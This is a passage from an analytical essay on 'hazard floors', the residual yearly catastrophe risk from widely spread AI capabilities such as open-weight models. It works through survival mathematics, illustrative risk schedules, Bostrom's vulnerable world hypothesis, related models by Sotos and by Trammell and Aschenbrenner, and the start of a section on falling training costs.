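# Hazard Floors from the Spread of Older AI Capabilities

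## What a hazard floor is and why it breaks a finite risk total

A hazard floor is a level below which the yearly chance of a catastrophe does not fall, whatever the leading AI developers do. It matters to anyone who would accept some risk from AI now on condition that the risk shrinks every year. The total risk over all future years can stay small if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough, but the total keeps growing if the yearly risk has a floor.

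A catastrophe here is an event above some stated severity, such as one that kills a very large number of people. Ordinary crime and data breaches do not count. The annual hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a whole period, such as a century. A risk ceiling is the highest annual hazard that a schedule allows in a given year.

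Schedules of this kind have long appeared in the study of nuclear war. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, supposed that the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and that each later year's chance is 80% of the previous year's. The chance of nuclear war over all time is then 5%. The political scientist Joseph Nye quotes this calculation in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) and finds the result tolerable. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made a similar proposal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent ruin. He wrote that humanity needs a "risk budget" for its entire future. The forum post *What is existential security* collects the relevant passages.

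Under such a schedule for AI, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, would make their part of the hazard a little smaller every year. But they control only that part. Computing gets cheaper, and researchers find algorithms that need less of it, so many other people can later acquire a capability that one company has this year.

Open weights help AI capabilities spread faster. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that turn an input into an output, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source" because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, but the weights alone are enough to use the model. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can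 never undo the release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept the file can upload it elsewhere. The original developer also cannot see what people do with the model or prevent them from training away its refusals. In February 2026 the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed.

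### Why the yearly hazards need a finite sum

If the annual hazard is h₁ in year 1, h₂ in year 2, and so on, the chance of getting through year 1 without a catastrophe is 1 − h₁. The chance for two years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), and the chance for n years is a product of n such factors. Survival here means getting through without a catastrophe, though most catastrophes would leave many people alive. If every annual hazard is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

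If the yearly hazards sum to infinity, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. The chance of surviving a year with hazard h is 1 − h, which is never larger than e^(−h). Multiplying these factors over n years shows that the chance of surviving all n is at most e^(−H), where H is the sum of the first n hazards. As n increases, H grows without limit and this bound shrinks to zero.

Now suppose that the sum is finite. Then from some year T onward, the hazards still to come add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so anyone who reaches year T has a better than even chance of never seeing a catastrophe. The chance of reaching year T is positive too, since it is a product of finitely many numbers above zero. Multiply the two and the result is positive. (A single year with a hazard of 1 would spoil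 this, which is why each hazard has to be below 1.)

The same result appears in several fields. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applies the same product to anything that either persists or perishes, from computer files to civilizations, and shows that any constant yearly risk, however small, makes the chance of lasting forever zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work in continuous time. In their model, the chance of survival is e^(−X), where X is the area under the hazard curve over time, and it is positive only if X is finite. They call X "cumulative risk", which can mislead because X can exceed 1. The probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X). The same condition appears in the statistics of human lifespans. If the total hazard stays finite, some share of cases never fails, and *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) calls that share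 the "cure fraction".

The hazards must therefore fall toward zero, but that alone does not guarantee a finite total. If the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit. It grows so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 years to reach 10 percentage points, so somebody concerned with the next few centuries could readily accept it.

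In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the same failure occurs when technology grows too quickly relative to improvements in safety. The hazard is a technology level multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1+t)², where t is the time in years. If technology grows more slowly than (1+t), the total hazard over all time is finite. If technology grows as (1+t)^1.5 and the safety factor is unchanged, the hazard still falls every year, but the total is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

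Nye objects to treating each year's risk like an independent coin toss, because people react to what has just happened to them. Nye argues that the chance of nuclear war was lower in 1963 precisely because it had been higher in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. This is a good objection to applying one constant annual risk over thousands of years. It doesn't undermine the finite-sum condition, because each annual hazard is already conditional on there having been no catastrophe so far. The yearly chances of survival can therefore be multiplied whether or not the years are independent. Nye's argument gives a reason to think that hazards can fall after a scare, and anyone who believes in a floor has to explain why they would stop falling.

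### A schedule with a floor under it

An invented example shows how much a floor can matter. Suppose the ceiling starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on. These ceilings add up to 1% divided by 0.1, or 10%. Cumulative risk is slightly lower, at about 9.5%, because a catastrophe in a later year counts only if none came before. Ord uses the same series with centuries in place of years, and gets a better than 90% chance that the catastrophe never comes.

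Now suppose that frontier developers use up the whole ceiling, and that people whom no frontier developer controls add a constant floor of 0.1% a year. At first the floor is only a tenth of the ceiling. But the ceiling keeps falling, and after 22 years it is 0.098%, below the floor. Over a century the floor adds 10 percentage points to the sum of the hazards, as much as the original schedule allows over all time.

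If the 0.1% floor also falls by 5% a year, its sum over all future years is finite. It equals 0.1% divided by 0.05, or 2 percentage points.

| Cumulative risk (invented figures) | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule alone | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| With a constant floor of 0.1% a year | 18% | 67% | 100% |
| With a floor that starts at 0.1% and falls 5% a year | 11% | 11% | 11% |

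The falling floor still ends up above the ceiling after 43 years, because it falls more slowly than the ceiling. So a breach of the ceiling and an infinite total are separate failures. Strictly, a floor that falls toward zero is no longer a floor, and the dispute is about which row of the table describes the world.

Lowering a constant floor delays catastrophe but doesn't prevent it. *Nuclear War*, by the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, compares playing Russian roulette with a six-chambered gun and a 600-chambered one. Someone who keeps playing with the larger gun can expect to live a hundred times as long, but will still eventually be shot. In the invented schedule, a floor of 0.01% would take a thousand years to add the 10 percentage points that a floor of 0.1% adds in a hundred.

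A low enough floor may still give people all the time they need, though. *What is existential security* includes the case of a risk that stays at 1 in 100 trillion a year for a trillion years, until some outside limit such as the death of the last stars. The total risk is then about 1%, even though the annual risk never falls. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards already set a floor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural chance of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, which adds at most about a tenth of a percentage point per thousand years. No plan for AI can reduce the total risk below that natural floor, and no sensible plan would try. For practical purposes, the height of the floor matters more than whether it is exactly zero. Over a century, a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10%, which is serious, while a risk of 0.0001% a year adds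 up to about 0.01%, which is negligible.

Nobody knows how high the floor is, and this uncertainty changes the long-run risk. Suppose there is an even chance that the floor is 0.2% a year and an even chance that there is no floor. The average is still 0.1%, but the floor's own contribution to cumulative risk after 1,000 years is 43%, compared with 63% for a floor that is certainly 0.1%, and it can never exceed 50%. Each century without a catastrophe is some evidence that there is no floor, so the annual hazard, given survival so far, drifts downward even if nobody does anything to reduce it. The chance that there is no floor is another example of a cure fraction. It doesn't help in the early years, when the hazard is still close to 0.1%.

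### Able actors, attempts and the chance of success

A figure like 0.1% needs a derivation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk of a given kind of cyberattack into the number of actors, the attempts each actor makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. For catastrophes, the damage factor can be dropped because an attempt counts as a success only if it reaches the stated severity. The figure is then the product of three numbers: able actors, attempts per actor per year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

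Suppose that one million people are able to attempt something catastrophic with the help of a widely available AI model. Almost none of them want to, so there is only one attempt per ten million actor-years, or one per decade across the whole group. If 1% of attempts succeed, there is on average one catastrophe per thousand years, a hazard of 0.1% a year. These numbers are invented, like the schedule, but they show how a population that is almost entirely harmless can still produce a floor.

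If access then grows a hundredfold, to 100 million people, and nothing else changes, there are ten attempts a year and the annual hazard is close to 10%. To bring it back to 0.1%, defenders have to cut each attempt's chance of success a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. This assumes that the newcomers are as willing and as competent as the first million, and they may well be neither. It also assumes that wider access does nothing for defense, although many of the newcomers will be defenders.

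It is hard to say how many people count as able to misuse an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can retrain a model on a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors, whose means are comparable to those of the model's original developer. The largest models still take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, and the four groups differ greatly in size, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mostly from the well-resourced end. That would keep the number of able actors low. But they also point out that a single capable team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. The number of able actors may therefore jump in a single day, with no gradual rise for defenders to watch.

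There are a little over eight billion people, so access can widen from one million able actors by a factor of about 8,000 at most. After that, any steady improvement in defense lowers the hazard again. This rules out the worst results of models in which the number of actors grows forever. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) has a chart on which growth of 1% a year cuts a 600-year survival time to about 190 years, with dotted lines as a caution wherever the number of actors has grown a million-fold. Even with this limit, at the rates above, eight billion able actors would make 800 attempts a year, and at 1% success there would be eight catastrophes a year. Defense would have to become 8,000 times better to bring the hazard back to its starting level. Population also doesn't limit the number of attempts, because one person with enough automated agents can make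 many.

The inputs to a hazard floor are very uncertain, some much more than others. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates on one attack scenario, in two rounds with a discussion between them. The experts gave fairly similar estimates of how far AI would raise probabilities, but disagreed much more on quantities, such as the number of actors and the number of attempts. A floor is the product of two such quantities and one probability, so if two experts differ only on attempts, by a factor of a hundred, their floors differ by the same factor. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their estimates could start from a long record of actual cyberattacks, while hardly any such record exists for catastrophes.

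The multiplication treats attempts as independent. Suppose ten attempts are made in one year, each with a 1% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. If all ten use the same altered model against the same weakness, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 1%. The expected number of successes is 0.1 in both cases, but in the correlated case all ten come at once. Correlation therefore lowers the annual hazard but makes a year with ten catastrophes far more likely, which matters if ten together are more than ten times as bad as one.

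Defenses protect less when their failures are correlated. Eubanks imagines somebody who stores data on hard drives and adds one more copy every year. If the drives fail independently, the data has a 29% chance of lasting forever, even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing each year. But if there is also any constant chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the drives at once, such as a comet, the chance of lasting forever is zero. That shared, constant risk is a hazard floor. Ten safeguards with a common weakness have the same problem. Tse and colleagues warn of such weaknesses where many applications rest on a few open base models, because a flaw in a base model passes to everything built on it.

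### A floor made of risks that each fade

A constant hazard floor can persist even if the danger from each capability fades, as long as new dangers arrive before the old ones have gone. The danger from any one capability ought to fade because defenders patch software, develop vaccines and learn to recognize particular attacks.

Suppose that every two years another capability spreads widely enough to add 0.05% to the annual hazard, and that defense halves each of these contributions every five years. Each contribution falls to 76% of its original size after two years and 57% after four. Just after a new arrival, the total is 0.05% × (1 + 0.76 + 0.57 + …), or about 0.21%. Just before the next arrival, it is about 0.16%. Starting from zero, the total gets most of the way to this range within 20 years and then moves up and down inside it forever, averaging 0.18%. The hazard from any single capability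 still falls toward zero, so someone who followed only one might reasonably conclude that defense was winning.

Each capability adds a finite amount, about 0.36 percentage points, to the sum of the hazards over its whole life. The total is infinite only because new capabilities never stop arriving. The average height of the floor is the size of each addition (0.05%) times the number of arrivals per year (one half) times the average life of a contribution (about 7.2 years, since each contribution halves every five years).

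If defense halved each contribution every two and a half years, the average floor would drop to 0.09% and stay there, because a one-off improvement lowers the floor without removing it. Longer gaps between arrivals also lower the average, but the total still grows without limit as long as equally dangerous capabilities keep arriving. The floor fades only if new dangerous capabilities stop arriving or defense keeps getting faster as they arrive. If arrivals stopped tomorrow, the existing contributions would add no more than about 1.5 points from then on. If faster defense made each capability's lifetime contribution a tenth smaller than the previous one's, the contributions would add up to 3.6 points, even if capabilities kept arriving forever.

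Ord thinks there may be only a limited number of new man-made risks, and that humanity may eventually reach a technological ceiling after which no more appear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on policy instead. They argue that as people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their future is worth more, so they will give up more consumption for safety, and that the hazard can therefore rise for a while and then fall quickly enough for its total to be finite. A later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), adds that where a risky technology already exists, further development can also lower risk by bringing solutions sooner.

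Both arguments are about why the present might be unusually dangerous, with a safer period after it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people mostly assert this without a strong defense. Their own answer does not account for a hazard floor, because their model has a single planner whose choice of more safety lowers the hazard everywhere. A hazard floor is the hazard that frontier developers' choices do not affect, so wealth will lower it only if someone else's choices affect it.

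### Who could lower the floor, and what it leaves for developers

Calling a floor irreducible is harmless as long as the writer specifies who cannot reduce it.

One developer can do little about a hazard that its competitors also create, because most of the risk remains if it pauses and they carry on. Anthropic gave this as its reason for rewriting its safety policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. A hazard can be irreducible for one developer and still disappear if a handful of companies agree to stop creating it or a government makes them stop.

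Some hazards would remain even if all frontier developers acted together, as the definition of a hazard floor requires. Published weights are the clearest case, since copies would still exist if every leading company shut down tomorrow. The companies would still have some influence over the floor's future height, because the new arrivals in the model of fading risks are capabilities that first appeared at the frontier. If the frontier stopped moving, arrivals would eventually stop too, unless cheaper computing and better algorithms let other people reach the next capability by themselves.

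Even when nobody can control the number of able actors, police can reduce the number of attempts, and defenders such as software engineers and vaccine makers can reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support the strongest claim, that nobody can lower the hazard at all. Nick Bostrom, the best-known proponent of the worry that technology may let very many people cause mass destruction, concludes that preventing it would take drastic measures, not that it is impossible. Hellman similarly held that scrapping every nuclear warhead would not end the danger, because people will always know how to build new ones, and took this as a reason to change how nations think about war.

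Whose hazard the ceiling limits matters most when the floor is close to the ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the total hazard, frontier developers may add only the difference between the ceiling and the floor. In the invented schedule with a constant floor, this allowance is 0.9% in the first year, 0.29% in the tenth and less than 0.01% in the twenty-second. From the twenty-third year on it is negative, so the annual hazard would exceed the ceiling even if every frontier developer shut down.

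At that point, a regulator could allow the companies no additional risk. That would at least be consistent, but it would not lower the floor, and it would stop work on models that might have helped defenders lower it.

An alternative is to cap developers' marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. Their own contributions can then have a finite sum again, which is useful, though the total risk still does not. The weakness is that each release looks minor beside what people can already download, and then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases from successive releases can compound in this way. In the model of fading risks, each new capability adds only 0.05%, but the standing hazard is more than three times as high. Publishing both overall and marginal risk helps, and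 according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's regular Risk Reports will assess both.

Developers could also earn an allowance by lowering the floor. A model that adds 0.02% to the annual hazard but helps defenders reduce it by 0.05% leaves everyone safer than no model at all. In principle this is the best of the three rules, because it rewards lowering the floor, which is the only way to make the total finite again. But someone would have to measure both effects to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the experts Murray and colleagues consulted could not agree on the number of attackers in one well-documented kind of cyberattack.

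## Bostrom's vulnerable world and the models of many dangerous actors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (working paper 2018, journal version 2019). Most balls so far have been white (helpful), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy. He also points out that people can't un-invent a technology.

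### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object would have been enough to make a bomb.

Szilard could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but he would have had to explain why, and each explanation would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but students would have guessed at the reason, and some would have got it right. Scientists abroad would have found the method independently. After a few cities were gone, governments might have tried to confiscate all the glass, but pieces would have remained for a long time. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists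 and people merely curious about what would happen would destroy many cities. A few hundred people acting separately could ruin civilization.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people and states have a wide range of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than ten years. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

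A world with a low hazard floor need not be vulnerable in any sense that would worry the people living in it, and Bostrom's examples are far worse than such a world.

Some people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. Almost none of them can do much harm now. The danger depends on how many of them could cause mass destruction and how much each could destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could as easily make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably end within a few years. Both Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological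 weapons.

Widespread access is only one way for a world to be vulnerable. Bostrom also imagines a world in which nuclear submarines were easy to track, so whichever superpower struck first would have escaped retaliation. The danger there comes from a couple of governments with strong incentives to strike first, even if few others have the weapons. In another case, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is in reality, and billions of ordinary people do the damage by driving cars. In the last, a physics experiment accidentally destroys the planet. A theory of how capabilities spread explains little about these cases, and a remedy that works against lone attackers may not help at all in them.

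### Four responses and what they cost

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change what people want, police them well enough to stop anyone preparing an attack, or build effective global governance.

Restricting technology in general would mean ending nearly all invention, which Bostrom regards as a catastrophe in its own right. A more modest version is to slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, so that the protection comes first. For example, Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This can delay the danger, but it can't solve the problem if attackers keep their advantage even after defenders have invented everything they can.

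Bostrom estimates that changing motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from an easy-to-use black ball by only 5% or 10%, whereas halving the number of attempts halves the hazard when the hazard is small. The reduction is so small because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Devastation would take about 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, but only one if that attacker could kill everybody. Bostrom treats each of the 3.9 powers of ten between a million and eight billion deaths per attacker as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers offsets only a doubling of destructiveness, which is 0.3 of a power of ten, so it prevents devastation in about 8% of cases at most. Bostrom does see a use for screening in the first few years, when only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use the technology.

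That leaves policing and global governance, and Bostrom thinks a general solution needs both. To show how far policing could go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones that transmit all the time. Software flags suspicious activity to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, since one state that refused could shelter the person who releases the pathogen. Ensuring that they all do would require some authority over states.

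Bostrom acknowledges that mass surveillance and world government are dangerous, but he discusses the dangers only briefly and doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh them. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. It could also let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives, and people who know that everything they say is recorded may become timid and conventional. A world government would give civilization a single point of failure. Bostrom also considers locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city, and expects that the public would accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed. With 8,000 plotters in the world, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

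Waiting until the danger is obvious would postpone these drawbacks, but a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that someone may switch the system fully on. Requiring several independent parties to approve each use might reduce that risk.

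Readers disagree about how much surveillance Bostrom endorses. A commenter on the forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that critics misread him, and that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if one malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions. The commenter is right that Bostrom's claim is conditional, but makes the condition too narrow. Bostrom also writes that a general capacity to handle inventions that democratize mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. Someone who wants that capacity before knowing which invention is coming would need the surveillance now.

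Universal surveillance could also add to the total risk it is meant to reduce. As the newsletter article *AI acceleration* explains, Ord counts a "world in chains", a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow, as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. If surveillance removed a hazard of 0.1% a year but brought a 0.1% yearly chance of such a regime, the sum of the yearly risks over all future years would still be infinite. Bostrom's more limited proposals avoid most of this problem. They include background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't own the machines. But these measures protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

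### Sotos and Cooper count the attackers

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos calculates how long a vulnerable civilization would last, which Bostrom doesn't do. Sotos uses the number of people whom biotechnology enables to end civilization, here called N, and each one's chance of doing so in a given year, here called p. The value of p depends on psychology and society.

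If each of N people independently has probability p of ending civilization in a given year, civilization survives y years with probability (1 − p)^(Ny). For small p, this is approximately e^(−Npy), so civilization's average lifetime is just under 1/(Np) years and its median is about 0.69/(Np).

Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual can serve as one input to the model. Suppose that one million people have the necessary skill, that one in a million of them belongs to the residual, and that each member of the residual makes one attempt in a 50-year career. If every attempt succeeds, p is one in 50 million a year and Np is 0.02, which gives an average lifetime of 50 years and a median of 35. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the median is about 3,500 years. Nobody knows the success rate to within a factor of a hundred, so we cannot use the model to determine whether the danger is to people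 now alive or to their distant descendants. Sotos estimated N from a database of biomedical papers and got median lifetimes of decades to centuries, even with values of p that he considered optimistic.

The model has something more robust to offer on growth in the number of able people. Let M be the median lifetime when that number is constant. If the number instead grows at a rate g, the median becomes ln(1 + gM)/g. With an M of 1,000 years, growth of 1% a year reduces the median to 240 years, and growth of 10% reduces it to 46. Now suppose the civilization starts out ten times as safe, with an M of 10,000 years. At 10% growth the median is 69 years, so a tenfold improvement at the start has bought only 23 more. While access is spreading fast, the speed of the spread matters much more than the initial danger. (Growth stops when everybody has access, but starting from a million people these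 examples end before then.)

Sotos is mainly writing about the Fermi paradox: the galaxy seems to have room for many civilizations, yet we see no sign of any. His model would explain this because half of the remaining civilizations are lost in each median lifetime, so after 80 median lifetimes only about one in 10^24 is left.

The model's weakest assumptions are that every civilization faces the same hazard and that the hazard never falls. If only one civilization in a thousand found a lasting defense, about one in a thousand would survive, and the estimate of one in 10^24 would be too low by 21 orders of magnitude.

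Joshua Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) makes the stronger claim that every community that reaches space destroys itself. Cooper argues that the computers that let a community build rockets also let it reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry almost immediately, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone. He discusses how humans might prevent this, mainly in the short term, but his argument explains why we see no signs of alien life only if prevention fails everywhere else. The lack of signs is poor evidence that it does, since we would also see none if life were rare.

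### What the models hold fixed

Holding p fixed means assuming that neither attackers nor defenders change. If defenders instead cut each attempt's chance of success by a fixed percentage every year, the hazard depends on whether access grows faster than defense improves. For the civilization with an M of 1,000 years, if access grows by 1% a year and defense improves by 2%, the hazard falls by about 1% a year and the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe is about 7%. If the two rates are reversed, the hazard rises by about 1% a year and the median lifetime is 240 years. The models of Sotos and Cooper don't show which case is more realistic. Bostrom allows for both, since he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. A vulnerability closes when protection becomes good enough and affordable, and it stays open forever if no such protection is possible.

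People are probably less willing to cause larger harms. Bostrom says in a footnote that people willing to use nuclear weapons are surely much rarer than people willing to hack computers maliciously. A value of p estimated from ordinary crime would therefore be far too high for mass murder, and even one estimated from mass murder may be too high for an attempt to kill everyone, including the attacker's own family. But p only has to exceed zero, and there are too few historical cases to estimate it.

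Attackers also influence one another. Bostrom expects that after one person carried out a nuclear attack, many more would think of doing the same. Attempts would then come in clusters, with long quiet periods between them. If civilization can survive the first attack, that attack would also warn the public, who might then demand the drastic policing they had refused before. This is Nye's argument that people react to a scare. A pathogen that kills billions after one release would give no such warning.

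The results of both models depend mostly on the assumption that one person's attempt is enough. That may not hold for biological attacks, because a very deadly disease often spreads less well. The hazard behaves quite differently when a catastrophe takes many successful attacks. Suppose it takes ten in the same year, and the attacks are independent. With an average of 20 successes a year, the chance of a catastrophe in any given year is 99.5%. With an average of ten it is 54%, with five it is 3%, and with one it is about one in nine million.

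If nukes were easy to make, police who prevented half the attacks could save civilization or make almost no difference, depending on how many attacks there would otherwise be. Attacks could rise from one a year to four without any noticeable risk of catastrophe, and then two more doublings could make the risk severe. Extrapolating a small, steady floor from past years would miss this change.

### Whether a high hazard can be temporary

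Many people who think the present danger is high also think it will pass. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace this idea of a "time of perils" to the philosopher Derek Parfit, the astronomer Carl Sagan and Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. At that rate, the chance of getting through ten centuries is 16%. Ord concludes that such a period must be short, because people will either bring the risk under control or fall victim to it. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect that people will bring the risk under control.

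David Thorstad asks what would bring the hazard down and keep it down. Riley Harris (2023) outlines his argument in *Summary*. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, forever. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on, which adds up to four. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, would raise the expected number to five. If the risk were 1% in every century, removing this century's risk would raise the expected number from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so a high risk that stays high makes it no more valuable to get safely through the present century than a low one does.

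Removing this century's risk brings an enormous gain only if the risk would soon fall anyway. If it drops from 20% to 0.1% per century after this century, removing this century's risk adds 200 expected centuries, compared with about 28 if the drop comes after ten dangerous centuries. People who think reducing risk now is overwhelmingly important are therefore assuming that it will fall soon.

The most developed reason to expect the hazard to fall is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model. In the model, technology determines how much a society could consume, and a planner chooses what fraction to consume. The rest goes to safety, through bans on risky production or through services such as pandemic detection. The hazard, δ = kA^α x^β, rises with both the level of technology, A, and the fraction consumed, x, where k, α and β are constants.

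The model requires β to be larger than α. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, the fraction consumed halves, so the hazard changes by a factor of 2 × (½)², or one half. A society that spends all its growth on safety therefore becomes safer. If β were no larger than α, it could become safer only by consuming less, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. Aschenbrenner wrote an earlier version of the paper alone, and in it he similarly warns that catastrophe may be impossible to avert under some assumptions.

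The hazard rises while the society is too poor to give up anything for safety and falls later, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. In the example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose inputs that put the hazard at about 0.1% a year today. It rises for about 25 years, to a little under 0.2%, and then starts to fall. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The chance of never having a catastrophe from today onward is only about 65%, even though a planner makes the best available choice every year.

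The fall in the hazard depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before and well-being approaches an upper limit, so rich people have little left to buy that is worth more than safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, in line with common estimates, and prove that the chance of lasting survival is positive only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard at time t falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the total hazard over all time to be finite.

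When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. With γ at 0.5 and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives a hazard of 0.5% a year. The planner could lower it but always prefers to consume a little more instead. The hazard can therefore stay constant even when the attackers could be controlled.

Even in the favorable case, the sacrifices are very large. The fraction of possible output that people consume eventually shrinks by 1.2% a year. After 200 years at that pace, they would consume about 9% of what they could, although their consumption would still be growing. For comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a great deal, such as output forgone because of safety regulation, but they also cite an argument that actual policy is far from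 optimal.

Thorstad's main objection to the earlier version of the model was that it made consumption the source of danger. That fits pollution better than engineered pathogens, which depend on what people know. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the current version avoids this objection, and it does tie the hazard directly to technology. But it still has a single planner, and a ban works only on people who obey it or whom the police can catch, unlike pandemic detection, which works no matter who made the pathogen.

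The model also leaves out rivalry. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that governments may pay for war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich their people are. Nuclear history supports this objection. By Bostrom's estimate, the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, and decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. The countries that spent the most were among the richest in the world.

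Bostrom's urn suggests another remedy, which is to stop developing new technology. This works if the danger comes from new discoveries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish this case from one in which the danger comes from what people already have. In that second case, stopping keeps the hazard at its current level, and a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. Easy nukes belong to the second case, since giving up further physics research would not take the existing method away from anyone. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually positive and may well be high.

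Trammell and Aschenbrenner include risk that no policy can affect in the discount rate, the rate at which the planner cares less about later years, rather than in the hazard curve. The 65% therefore leaves it out. If their example also had an unavoidable hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the next thousand years would be about a quarter.

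## The falling cost of matching an earlier AI model

Once a frontier developer has trained a model with a dangerous capability, how many others can train a similar one depends largely on the price. The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to introduce a simple model of how AI capabilities spread.

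### The access effect and the performance effect

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, or "compute". Training gets cheaper when chips do more operations per dollar or when algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. If i is the sum invested, fₕ converts dollars into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance, then performance is fₐ(fₕ(i)). For a given input, both functions increase over time.

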